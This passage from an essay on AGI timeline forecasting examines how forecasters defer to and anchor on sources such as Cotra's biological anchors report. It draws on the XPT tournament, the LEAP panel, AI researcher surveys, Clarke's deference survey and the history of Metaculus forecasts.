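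Even in a decentralised network, the group's average doesn't always become more accurate. When Becker ran a similar experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the groups' averages hardly changed. In the Zurich experiment, where everyone also had the same influence, the error of the average fell only slightly, and part of that fall may have been luck. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the arithmetic mean they saw was usually far above the truth. For the population density of Switzerland, 184 people per square kilometre, the mean of the first guesses was 2,644, while their geometric mean, which the researchers used to measure the group's accuracy, was 132. Seeing the inflated mean pulled the low guesses up towards the right answer.

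The shape of the first guesses explains much of the disagreement between these studies, according to Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, who reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They modelled a group with one central person as

group's estimate = ω × (central person's first guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of everyone's first guesses)

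where ω runs from 0, if everyone has an equal say, to 1, if the central person decides alone. When the first guesses included a few extremely high ones, as in Zurich, groups with more centralised influence tended to have smaller errors. A few absurd guesses can ruin a plain average, and a central person picked at random is unlikely to be one of the people who made them. When the guesses were closer to a symmetrical bell curve, centralised influence made the error larger.

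Open discussion behaves like a centralised network because some people talk more or persuade better than others. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses this to explain why discussion sometimes works better than exchanging only numbers and sometimes works worse.

A timeline report read by most of the field puts its author at the centre of the network. Such a report may not help the crowd, even though AGI forecasts have a long tail of very late dates, which in this model favours centralised influence. Forecasting sites and surveys usually quote medians, which a few very late dates barely affect, so a central figure has less to correct. The central person in the model is also chosen at random, whereas people who spend a year writing about AGI probably expect it sooner than most forecasters do.

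### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The closest test on AI dates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, held it over four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, which the organisers later combined into larger mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and people could revise their forecasts again. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. For questions that would take decades to settle, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

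*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts of when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions from many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. These are roughly the criteria of the Metaculus general AI question without the model car requirement. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

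The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38% over the tournament. If this happened entirely because they moved towards a common date, each of them gave the group's view a weight of about 0.38. That is close to the 36% that Tversky and Kahneman got from a wheel of fortune, though the superforecasters had months of argument to justify moving. The spread among the AI experts grew by 35%, but only nine of them answered, so one or two people changing their minds could account for the increase.

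Another question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would say by a given year that AGI existed. The first three rows of the table show the answers, and the last two show the probability, according to Cotra's model, that a developer could afford the computation for transformative AI.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
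| Superforecasters: Bostrom affirms AGI | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts: Bostrom affirms AGI | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% |
| AI experts only (five people): Bostrom affirms AGI | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% |
| Cotra's model with her own 2020 inputs | about 8% | about 46% | about 78% |
| Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs | about 3% | about 20% | 61% |

The experts' figure for 2050 is within a point of Cotra's, but this is weak evidence that they copied her report. The two numbers are about different events, the expert figure comes from at most 15 people, and the figures for 2030 and 2100 don't match.

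The last row uses the tournament superforecasters' predictions of the price of computation, the amount developers would spend on the largest training run, and the speed of algorithmic progress. The institute put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of how much computation a transformative system needs. The chance that this computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to about 2080. Most of the difference came from the superforecasters predicting slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computation. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the tournament's forecasters expected anyone to spend on a training run by 2024.

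So the superforecasters had not taken these inputs from Cotra. With their inputs, her model gives almost the same figure for 2050 as they gave for Bostrom's announcement. But Hadshar warns against reading this output as their view, because the model also depends on parameters they never forecast.

The teams' written arguments show whose forecasts they were reading. Hadshar quotes from nine teams, and one of them, team 341, cited Cotra with approval on both AGI questions. On the first, it called her forecast, Ray Kurzweil's and the Metaculus community prediction some of the strongest arguments for an early date, and added that without strong arguments to the contrary "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question. On the second, it noted that Cotra had recently moved her timeline earlier and that the Metaculus AGI date had moved 15 years earlier in recent months.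 It also went through Holden Karnofsky's probabilities, some of which came from the biological anchors report. Team 343 mentioned the biological anchors method only to object that it assumes no major bottlenecks lie ahead. Hadshar quotes only a selection of the arguments, so other teams may also have used the report.

These passages are the clearest evidence so far that forecasters read Cotra and Metaculus and gave them weight, though only limited weight. Team 341 pointed out that its question was easier than the Metaculus one, which then had a median of 2043, so the team's date should be earlier. It then suggested that Metaculus was underestimating how hard it is for an AI to generalise across tasks. When the tournament closed, Metaculus's general AI date was 2040, 20 years before the superforecasters' median of 2060. Nobody knows what that median would have been without Cotra and Metaculus,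 because the tournament had no comparison group that had never heard of either. It could have been 2060 anyway, or 2090.

A later survey showed how much a question's wording can matter. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, although their forecast for Bostrom's announcement had been 20.5% by 2050. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT's release on 30 November should, if anything, have moved the forecasts earlier. A researcher measuring the effect of reading a report has to distinguish it from this much inconsistency.

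### The 2024 debate study

After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were worried experts. They spent weeks explaining their reasoning to each other and looking for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

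The median fell from 25% to 20% among the worried experts and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each group moved by about a fifth of its starting estimate, but nearly all of the movement in percentage points was on the worried side. The worried group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The best short-term question found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

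This is much less convergence than in the laboratory, probably mainly because of how the institute chose participants. It picked people who disagreed, and most had thought about the subject for a long time, whereas the students in Zurich had no particular attachment to their guesses about Swiss murders. Although the debate was about risk, dates are part of the disagreement, since people who expect powerful AI this decade have more reason to worry about it this century.

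### From trivia questions to AGI

None of these experiments compared forecasters randomly chosen to read a timeline report with forecasters who were not given it. Such a test would be easy to run. Each forecaster would give a date, then half would read the report while the other half read an equally long account of the same benchmarks and trends without the author's date or argument. Everyone would then give a second date. The difference between the two groups' changes in date would measure the effect of the author's interpretation of the evidence.

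Until someone runs that test, we have to rely on the laboratory results, some of which apply to AGI forecasting better than others. The rise in confidence in Zurich should carry over well, because it happened without feedback and AGI forecasters get hardly any. A forecaster who sees her own date and everyone else's converge on the early 2030s will probably feel surer of it, whether or not the crowd has learned anything.

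The gain in accuracy that Becker and colleagues found is less likely to carry over to AGI forecasts. It depends on accurate people revising their estimates less than others do, which makes sense for trivia, where people have some idea of what they know. With AGI, the forecasters who revise least may be those with a reputation to protect, and the average would then move towards their forecasts whether or not they were right.

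Anchoring probably affects people who forecast soon after reading a timeline report, because the report's date is relevant and few readers know enough to ignore it. It is harder to say how long the effect lasts. In the metastudy, putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little difference, but that delay lasts only seconds, and a Metaculus user may forecast months after reading a report.

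The reader's starting point probably matters more than any of this. Students with no settled opinion moved a long way towards numbers that deserved little trust, while experienced people who had already worked out their views barely moved after weeks of argument. If timeline reports work the same way, they have the most effect on newcomers who don't yet have a date in mind, and the least on people who write such reports themselves.

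## Surveys of whom people follow and of people outside the forecasting community

In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI timelines, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on the subject. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did.

Respondents in Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) most often named Cotra and themselves, meaning their own view of the evidence. Each came up at least twice as often as any other source. Next came Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each of these four came up at least about twice as often as any of the remaining sources, which included Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers, so Cotra came up at least about four times as often as any of those.

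Clarke had expected Metaculus and the researcher surveys to rank higher, but was glad they didn't. Many respondents to the researcher surveys seem to contradict themselves, and forecasting isn't part of their job.

Clarke also counted the answers in clusters of people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of the popular names fell into the same cluster, which contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report itself. Karnofsky drew on the report for his own probabilities, and the report cites Christiano's opinion on how fast algorithms had been improving. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as their three choices was therefore relying on little more than one source.

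The survey grew out of a worry in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that everyone's view might trace back to about ten people. Clarke thought this would make people too sure of their dates, and that groups who often talk to each other would settle on similar timelines for no good reason. A commenter described seeing something like it in 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass some threshold, which he no longer remembers, and when he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He tracked down a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen opinions had provided about as much evidence as his alone.

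### How far to believe the answers

The 91 respondents were volunteers who found the survey through a post arguing that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves, which gave anyone who had done so an extra reason to answer. Clarke suspected that this inflated the number of people who named themselves, partly because "it's cool to say you have inside views" (an inside view is one's own model of the question). A commenter thought the results might be better described as whom people claim to defer to, since admitting to having no view is uncomfortable even on an anonymous form.

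One survey respondent later wrote that they had probably given "inside view" as an answer, though they couldn't remember. Their view had actually consisted of some disagreement with other people's methods and some intuitions picked up from the people around them. They said Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them heavily, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

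The line between deferring and having a view is also vague. Clarke left respondents to decide how much of an argument they had to check before the conclusion counted as their own. A commenter on the earlier post described how easily someone can hear technical reasons for an AI timeline and think she is updating on them, when she is really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself.

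These problems all suggest that the survey overstates how many people rely on their own view. It may also overstate Cotra's influence, because someone who copied her date and someone who shifted theirs by a few months in response to it would both have written down her name. Manski showed that researchers need to know whose views people attend to before they can measure influence, and Clarke collected that information for these 91 people. But the survey didn't ask for anyone's date, so it can't show how much Cotra changed their dates. It also took place a month before ChatGPT was released and two and a half years before AI 2027 was published.

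### The most popular source starts to defer

Cotra wrote in a comment on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion between her, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, that she now defers "heavily" to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to engineers like him at Redwood and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She thinks they understand the important arguments as deeply as she does and have far more practical experience with the newest systems, which she doesn't regularly use in her own work.

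Cotra had a good reason to defer to Greenblatt, and her forecast is probably better for it. She was like the teacher in the bridge story, who trusts the reporter because the reporter has talked to the engineers. But anyone who kept deferring to Cotra after that was largely deferring to Greenblatt, possibly without knowing it. A reader who sees that the two have similar dates learns very little from the second one.

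Greenblatt has given a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe if he ignored other people's forecasts, "to avoid deference cascades". When he takes those forecasts into account, his distribution becomes a bit wider and its median a bit later, though he thinks the difference is small. He also says he can't fully separate the two views, because he formed his own by talking to a wide range of people.

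In the example of the fifty forecasters, Greenblatt would publish his private estimate instead of the average of that estimate and the report. That helps anyone combining many forecasts, but it slightly misleads a reader who wants his best guess, because the date he states is earlier than the one he would bet on. Most forecasters don't say which of the two they are publishing, and readers need to know that to use a forecast properly.

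### Borrowing a model and borrowing a date

Clarke's post included example answers for people who are asked about their timelines. In one, an imaginary person defers to Cotra because nobody else seems to have thought about the question as much. In another, an imaginary person spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model and got a median of 2030, so they relied on her model but not her date.

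Kokotajlo did roughly what the second person did. He recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. He was also the reader who urged people to derive their timelines from variations on her model. He objected to averaging its date with one from another method, and thought people should instead adjust the model for whatever they believed it left out.

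A simplified version of the model shows what two such people would have in common. Suppose one reader accepts that training a transformative model takes twelve orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3 did, and that effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year. Counting from 2020, that takes about 22 years, which gives 2042. A second reader accepts the same growth rate but thinks the requirement is six orders of magnitude lower, which gives 2031. Nobody comparing these dates would suspect copying. If both then learn that effective computation has actually been growing 10.7-fold a year, their dates move to 2032 and 2026. Both original dates were wrong partly because they used the same growth rate, and this shared error became apparent only when the rate was corrected.

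Forecasts can therefore depend on the same source even when their dates differ, and people who borrow a model may revise their dates together while still disagreeing. They do contribute more information of their own than people who borrow the date. The second reader's lower requirement is a separate judgement, so averaging the two dates would reduce any error in the requirement, but not the error in the growth rate, which both readers share.

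Yudkowsky doubts that Cotra's model influenced Kokotajlo's date. He argued in an exchange with Kokotajlo that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure which caused which. If Yudkowsky is right, people who use the model depend on Cotra less than they appear to, because they would have given the same date anyway. Kokotajlo's account would mean that her report helped produce a date more than twenty years earlier than its own.

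The participants in *AI Timelines* all knew Cotra's report but disagreed widely about dates. Cotra wrote it, Kokotajlo had reworked it, and Erdil worked at Epoch AI, whose staff had judged it the most convincing model of its type. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, they gave medians of 4 years (Kokotajlo), 13 years (Cotra) and 40 years (Erdil). At least among people who know the subject this well, reading the report did not mean accepting its date.

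A reader who has spent less time on the subject might still be guided by these people. One who later reviewed the discussion wrote that their timeline had been slightly shorter than Cotra's at the time and was now about halfway between hers and Kokotajlo's (using a geometric average, which would be about seven years on the remote-jobs question). This shift towards Kokotajlo's views could mean that the reader trusted him more or had seen evidence that supported his views.

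### AI researchers before and after the report

Forum users' forecasts can't show what timelines would have been without the reports, because so many of these users have read the reports or talked to people who have. AI researchers are a better comparison group. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, only 7.6% of them said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts didn't ask whether they had read Cotra's report, so this is only a rough guide to their exposure to the reports.

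The researchers answered two questions about human-level AI. The first was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that the same would be true of every occupation. The medians below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

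| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates themselves are not very reliable. The two questions describe nearly the same event, but in 2023 their medians were almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who gave the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those who gave the probability that it would be feasible within ten, twenty or forty years gave answers that implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning thousands of answers into one curve also takes several judgement calls, first in fitting a distribution to each person's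 answers and then in combining the distributions.

A date in the 2040s doesn't show that someone has read Cotra's report. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013, before that report came out, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. The survey's definition was easier to meet, since it covered most professions instead of every task.

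Changes between the AI Impacts surveys are more informative than the dates, because the questions barely changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the 2016 questions and went to authors from the same two conferences. (Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, so its results can't fill the gap.)

Cotra's report came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Over those six years, the researchers' date for machine intelligence moved one year earlier, and their date for full automation moved 28 years later. The people closest to the report moved their dates much earlier, and in less time. Cotra's own median went from 2052 to 2040 in two years. The median on Metaculus's general AI question was about 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, and was 2039 by October 2022.

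The early shift could mean that the report changed its readers' views, or that those readers were following language models more closely than the average conference author, who may have been working on something else. GPT-3 appeared a few months before the report, and the same people tended to be interested in both. The comparison does show that the early shift wasn't a response to news that affected everyone in AI equally.

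In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the researchers' date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Lifland, who follows the timeline reports closely, moved his median 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, perhaps partly because of Cotra's update. As far as anyone knows, most of the researchers had no such influence, yet the group's date moved about as far.

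Lifland moved further in proportion to the time remaining. His median fell from about 28 years away to 14, a cut of half, while the researchers' fell from 37 years to 24, a cut of about a third. Proportion is a reasonable measure because someone who expects AGI in five years can't move their date 13 years earlier. Even by this measure, a group that mostly doesn't follow timeline reports made a large part of the shift that a close follower made. The events of that year could therefore have moved the forecasters a long way without any report.

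The researchers' shift to earlier dates probably did not come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, but people from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample. Anchoring on the previous survey probably does not explain the shift either. The 2023 invitations linked to earlier results, so anyone who looked would have seen a median of about 2060, which should have kept their own date closer to 2060.

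The survey's forecasts for individual tasks give a better reason to doubt that researchers were simply responding to the evidence. The survey repeated 32 tasks from 2022, such as folding laundry and beating the best human players at Angry Birds. Their expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. If the researchers had decided that AI was advancing faster across the board, a task they had put ten years away should have moved about three years earlier, in line with the cut of a third for machine intelligence.

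Something other than a general speeding-up must therefore explain part of the 13 years. Two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers appeared in 2023, and a researcher who saw eminent colleagues sign them might have brought her AGI date forward without changing her forecast for laundry. That would be deference to the signatories rather than to a timeline report. Or researchers may have concluded from ChatGPT that one system can learn to do many things, which matters more for a question about every task than for a question about one. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations, because respondents weren't asked why they had changed their minds and most of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022.

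Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ*, a set of answers about the survey's methods, that AI Impacts had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. Those results might help, because they would cover a period with its own model releases and reports.

### Experts in the spring of 2026

The LEAP panel gives a more recent view from outside the forecasting community. Few of its experts build AI for a living. The 277 experts who answered its second set of questions in 2025 included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

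In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

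The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is earlier than an unconditional median would be. Given an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, at about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation treats the medians of several answers as if one person had given them all. The panel's figure that is comparable to a median from Metaculus or Lifland is therefore probably some years later than 2050.

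The panel's test for AGI is easier than the one in the AI Impacts survey, because it covers only non-physical tasks and allows a system to fail a tenth of them. In 2026 the panel nevertheless gave a later date for AGI than AI researchers had given in 2023 for machines that can do every task.

Part of the reason may be that the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and people could go on disagreeing for years after a system had met the criteria. Questions about what other panelists will say are also easy to misread. According to an update to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its account of an earlier question of this kind after the blogger titotal explained a mistake in how it had treated the answers.

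A year after AI 2027 came out, the panel's median was 19 years later than Lifland's at publication and 22 years later than Kokotajlo's, so most of these experts can't have taken their date from the report. It may still have made them somewhat less sure of a late date, and a single median can't rule that out.

The panel first gave a date for AGI in this form in Wave 8, so there is no earlier date to compare it with. The institute did repeat a question from its first wave, held in the summer of 2025, about how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which rates credit cards 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

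| Group | Mean forecast, summer 2025 | Mean forecast, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts and superforecasters in the table are 264 people who answered both times, so their shift can't come from a change in who took part. The superforecasters moved most, which narrowed their gap with the experts from 0.36 points to 0.17. The public hardly moved and fell further behind. The institute publishes each wave's results, so the superforecasters may have seen the experts' answers and given them some weight. They may also have moved more because they followed AI news more closely than the public and started out more sceptical than the experts.

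About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of the decreases are surely noise, because someone who gives an unusually high answer once will tend to give a lower one the next time, even if nothing has influenced them in between. Other participants may have been pulled down towards a common view, since news of fast progress shouldn't lead many people to expect less from AI.

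The panel doesn't appear to have been following Metaculus. 80,000 Hours notes that the median date on Metaculus's general AI question moved two years later, to 2033, over the year to February 2026. Over a largely overlapping period, the panelists became slightly more impressed by AI. An AGI date and an importance score measure different things, so they need not move together, but a panel that followed Metaculus would more likely have lowered its expectations.

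### One source counted several times

Most people never see the separate surveys, only a summary that lists several forecasts together, often with an average. Even Epoch AI's January 2023 review, one of the more careful summaries, shows how one source can be counted more than once.

In Epoch AI's review, eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, with separate lists for explicit models and judgement-based forecasts. Cotra's report got an average weight of 0.50, the highest of any model, while her personal 2022 forecast got 0.17 on the judgement-based list. The review states that her personal dates come from the same model as her report, with updated inputs. It avoids the most obvious double counting by not averaging the two lists together, but a reader who did so would count her model twice.

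Double counting can also happen inside the second list. Karnofsky's forecast, which got a weight of 0.12, draws on several of the models in the first list. Samotsvety, which got the highest weight, had recently made its timeline much shorter. According to Epoch AI, this was largely because it had moved from models based on historical rates of change to models based on the details of the technology, a category that includes Cotra's. Metaculus forecasters could also have read her report.

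Nobody knows how much of each forecast comes from Cotra's model. The table below uses guessed shares to show how the arithmetic works: all of Cotra's own forecast, half of Karnofsky's, a quarter each of Samotsvety's and Metaculus's, and none of the AI researchers'.

| Forecast by judgement | Weight in Epoch AI's average | Assumed share from Cotra's model | Weight that her model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
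| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 25% | 0.10 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Cotra (2022) | 0.17 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 50% | 0.06 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 0.08 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.39 |

On these assumptions, a reader would think that Cotra accounted for 17% of the average when her model really accounted for 39%. If Samotsvety and Metaculus had not relied on her at all, instead of for a quarter of their forecasts, her share would be 23%, so the estimate depends mostly on how much those two groups relied on her.

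Epoch AI noted that staff who gave Cotra's model a high weight tended to give her personal forecast a high weight too. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published weights, is about 0.6. It falls to about 0.3 without one person, who gave 0.83 to the model and 0.47 to the forecast, so with only eight people, that person could account for most of the correlation. Still, a staff member who was convinced by the report could express that opinion in both weights.

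The AI Impacts survey got the lowest weight in the list, 0.08, and researcher surveys also ranked low among Clarke's respondents. This is reasonable, since the answers depend so much on how the questions are worded. But of the five forecasts, the AI Impacts survey is the least likely to have been influenced by Cotra. An average that weights forecasts only by how accurate each one seems will tend to favour well-informed people who have read the same things over less careful people who would make different mistakes.

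When Grace and colleagues compared their survey with other forecasts, they reused four from Epoch AI's review (Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky) and described their own dates for machine intelligence as similar. They also listed Cotra's report among the explicit models. Readers of the comparison see the survey's dates agreeing with four other forecasts, but would have to check the original sources to learn that Cotra and Karnofsky were both at Open Philanthropy and had used the same model.

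Newer lists have the same problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how fifteen forecasts moved between 2023 and April 2026. Three of them belong to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote AI 2027 together. Cotra and Greenblatt each have a line, although Cotra has said that she defers to Greenblatt. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose dates are among the latest, worked together at Epoch AI before founding a company together. The chart is useful for seeing how each person's view has changed, but counting its lines would overstate how many experts independently support the early dates or the late ones.

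## Crowd forecasts after the biological anchors report and the model releases of 2022 and 2023

Surveys taken a year or more apart can show that a group changed its dates, but not in which month. Metaculus updates its community prediction as forecasts come in, so its record is better for finding the effect of a single report or model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten years by 2025. It adds that Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI.

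That summary leaves out a large reversal. On the question about weakly general AI (3479), the forecast date moved earlier in 2020, then about fifteen years later by late 2021, and then earlier again by more than fifteen years. Most of the readings in the table come from sources that noted the date at the time, including comments on the forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), The Decoder's spring 2023 news story *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), by a blogger who kept checking the page. The 2020 and October 2022 figures for the general AI question (5121) come from 80,000 Hours and Epoch AI.

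| When | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open |
| Second half of 2020 | 2032 | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| October 2022 | | 2039 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
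| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

Chris Leong's post refers only to "AGI", but he must have meant the weak question. He reported a fall of six years to 2036, which fits a starting date of 2042, not 2057. Ryan Carey, commenting on the post, also described criteria that AI had nearly met.

### The rise in 2021

Cotra posted the draft of her biological anchors report in September 2020, a month after the forecast on the weak question reached a low of 2032. By October 2021 the forecast had risen to a high of 2047. Cotra's median of 2052 could have led forecasters to choose later dates. Greg Colbourn, who recorded the low and the high in a comment on Leong's post, suggested instead that the forecast moved later because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

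If the report caused the rise from 2032 to 2047, the crowd gave it a lot of weight. The forecast moved three quarters of the way to 2052, whereas the Many Labs participants moved at most about half of the way between anchors. The crowd would also have been using a date for the wrong event, because weakly general AI is much easier to achieve than transformative AI. Early in 2021, when the crowd's date for weakly general AI was about 2035, Cotra thought this was a reasonable median for the event as Metaculus defined it, and said her own best guess might be even sooner. A forecaster who deferred to her on that question would have stopped at 2035, so going on towards 2052 would have required taking the headline date and ignoring the difference between the events.

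The timing is inconclusive. Another commenter put the date at 2032 in November 2020, two months after the draft came out, so the first readers don't seem to have changed the date. But the report became better known in early 2021. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum that began on 1 February, Cotra (2021) mentions an 80,000 Hours podcast about her work from the week before.

Kokotajlo told Cotra there that when people asked about his timelines he would say "It's like Ajeya's, except...". His median was about 2032, so one of the report's closest readers kept a date that the crowd forecast was moving away from. Cotra replied that most lasting disagreements about timelines come from people weighing hard-to-settle considerations differently, and that changing someone's mind about these is slow even in person. If she was right, her report is more likely to have influenced newcomers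 than people who already had a date.

The two Metaculus questions allow a better test because 2052 lay between their dates. By spring 2022, the forecast for weak AGI had risen from 2032 to 2042, and the forecast for general AI had fallen from about 2070 to 2057. Both had moved closer to 2052, as they would if forecasters had shifted towards the report's date.

The path between those readings doesn't fit as well. A plot of the general AI forecasts appears beneath *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), and the writer gwern pointed out that the date drifted later throughout 2021. So the fall from 2070 must have happened in the question's first months, and the date then rose alongside the weak AGI date. By the end of 2021 it was probably past 2052 and moving away from Cotra's median. A loss of optimism among forecasters explains the rise in both dates better than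 Cotra's report does.

The passage of time without AGI is not enough to explain the rise. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median always stays the same distance ahead, so the fourteen months from August 2020 to October 2021 would have made the median date only fourteen months later. A disappointing year can move the median much further if a forecaster is unsure whether making existing models bigger will be enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will, in which case AGI arrives by 2032, and that otherwise AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year between 2032 and 2088. Her median is 2032. If a year without GPT-4 lowers the first chance from 50% to 30%, her median moves to 2048.

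That example only works if 2021 was a disappointing year, and gwern didn't think it was. He remembered a great deal of research that year showing that bigger models kept getting better. Forecasters waiting for one famous product may have paid less attention to it.

Some of the rise may also be due to a change in who was forecasting. About 20 people had forecast on the weak question by early 2020 and 284 by March 2022, so nearly everyone joined while the date was falling and rising. A few early optimists could have produced the 2032 date, and a larger, more typical group the 2047 date.

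Forecasters may also have read the question differently. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) mentions ambiguities in the AGI question serious enough to have prevented anyone from settling it. The forecaster Matthew Barnett proposed fixes for them. Under its current rules, Metaculus may clarify an open question if this doesn't substantially change the meaning. Someone who noticed that a single system had to pass the language tests and also play *Montezuma's Revenge* might reasonably have added several years to their forecast.

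Cotra's report may have influenced some of the people who joined in 2021, but the record can be explained without it.

### April 2022

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), called the fall that April the sharpest correction in the weak question's two-year history. He linked it to three advances: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions; Google's large language model PaLM; and DeepMind's Chinchilla model and paper. The paper suggested that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get better results with the same computation.

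He wasn't sure this was enough. The fall had halved the remaining time, from about twenty years to ten, and he thought there had been four or five equally exciting advances in the past decade.

Ordinary news could have been enough to move the crowd's date, because it can change the median by a very large amount when opinion is divided. If three good results raise the torn forecaster's chance that bigger models will work from 30% back to 50%, her median returns from 2048 to 2032, which is about where the crowd's date ended up.

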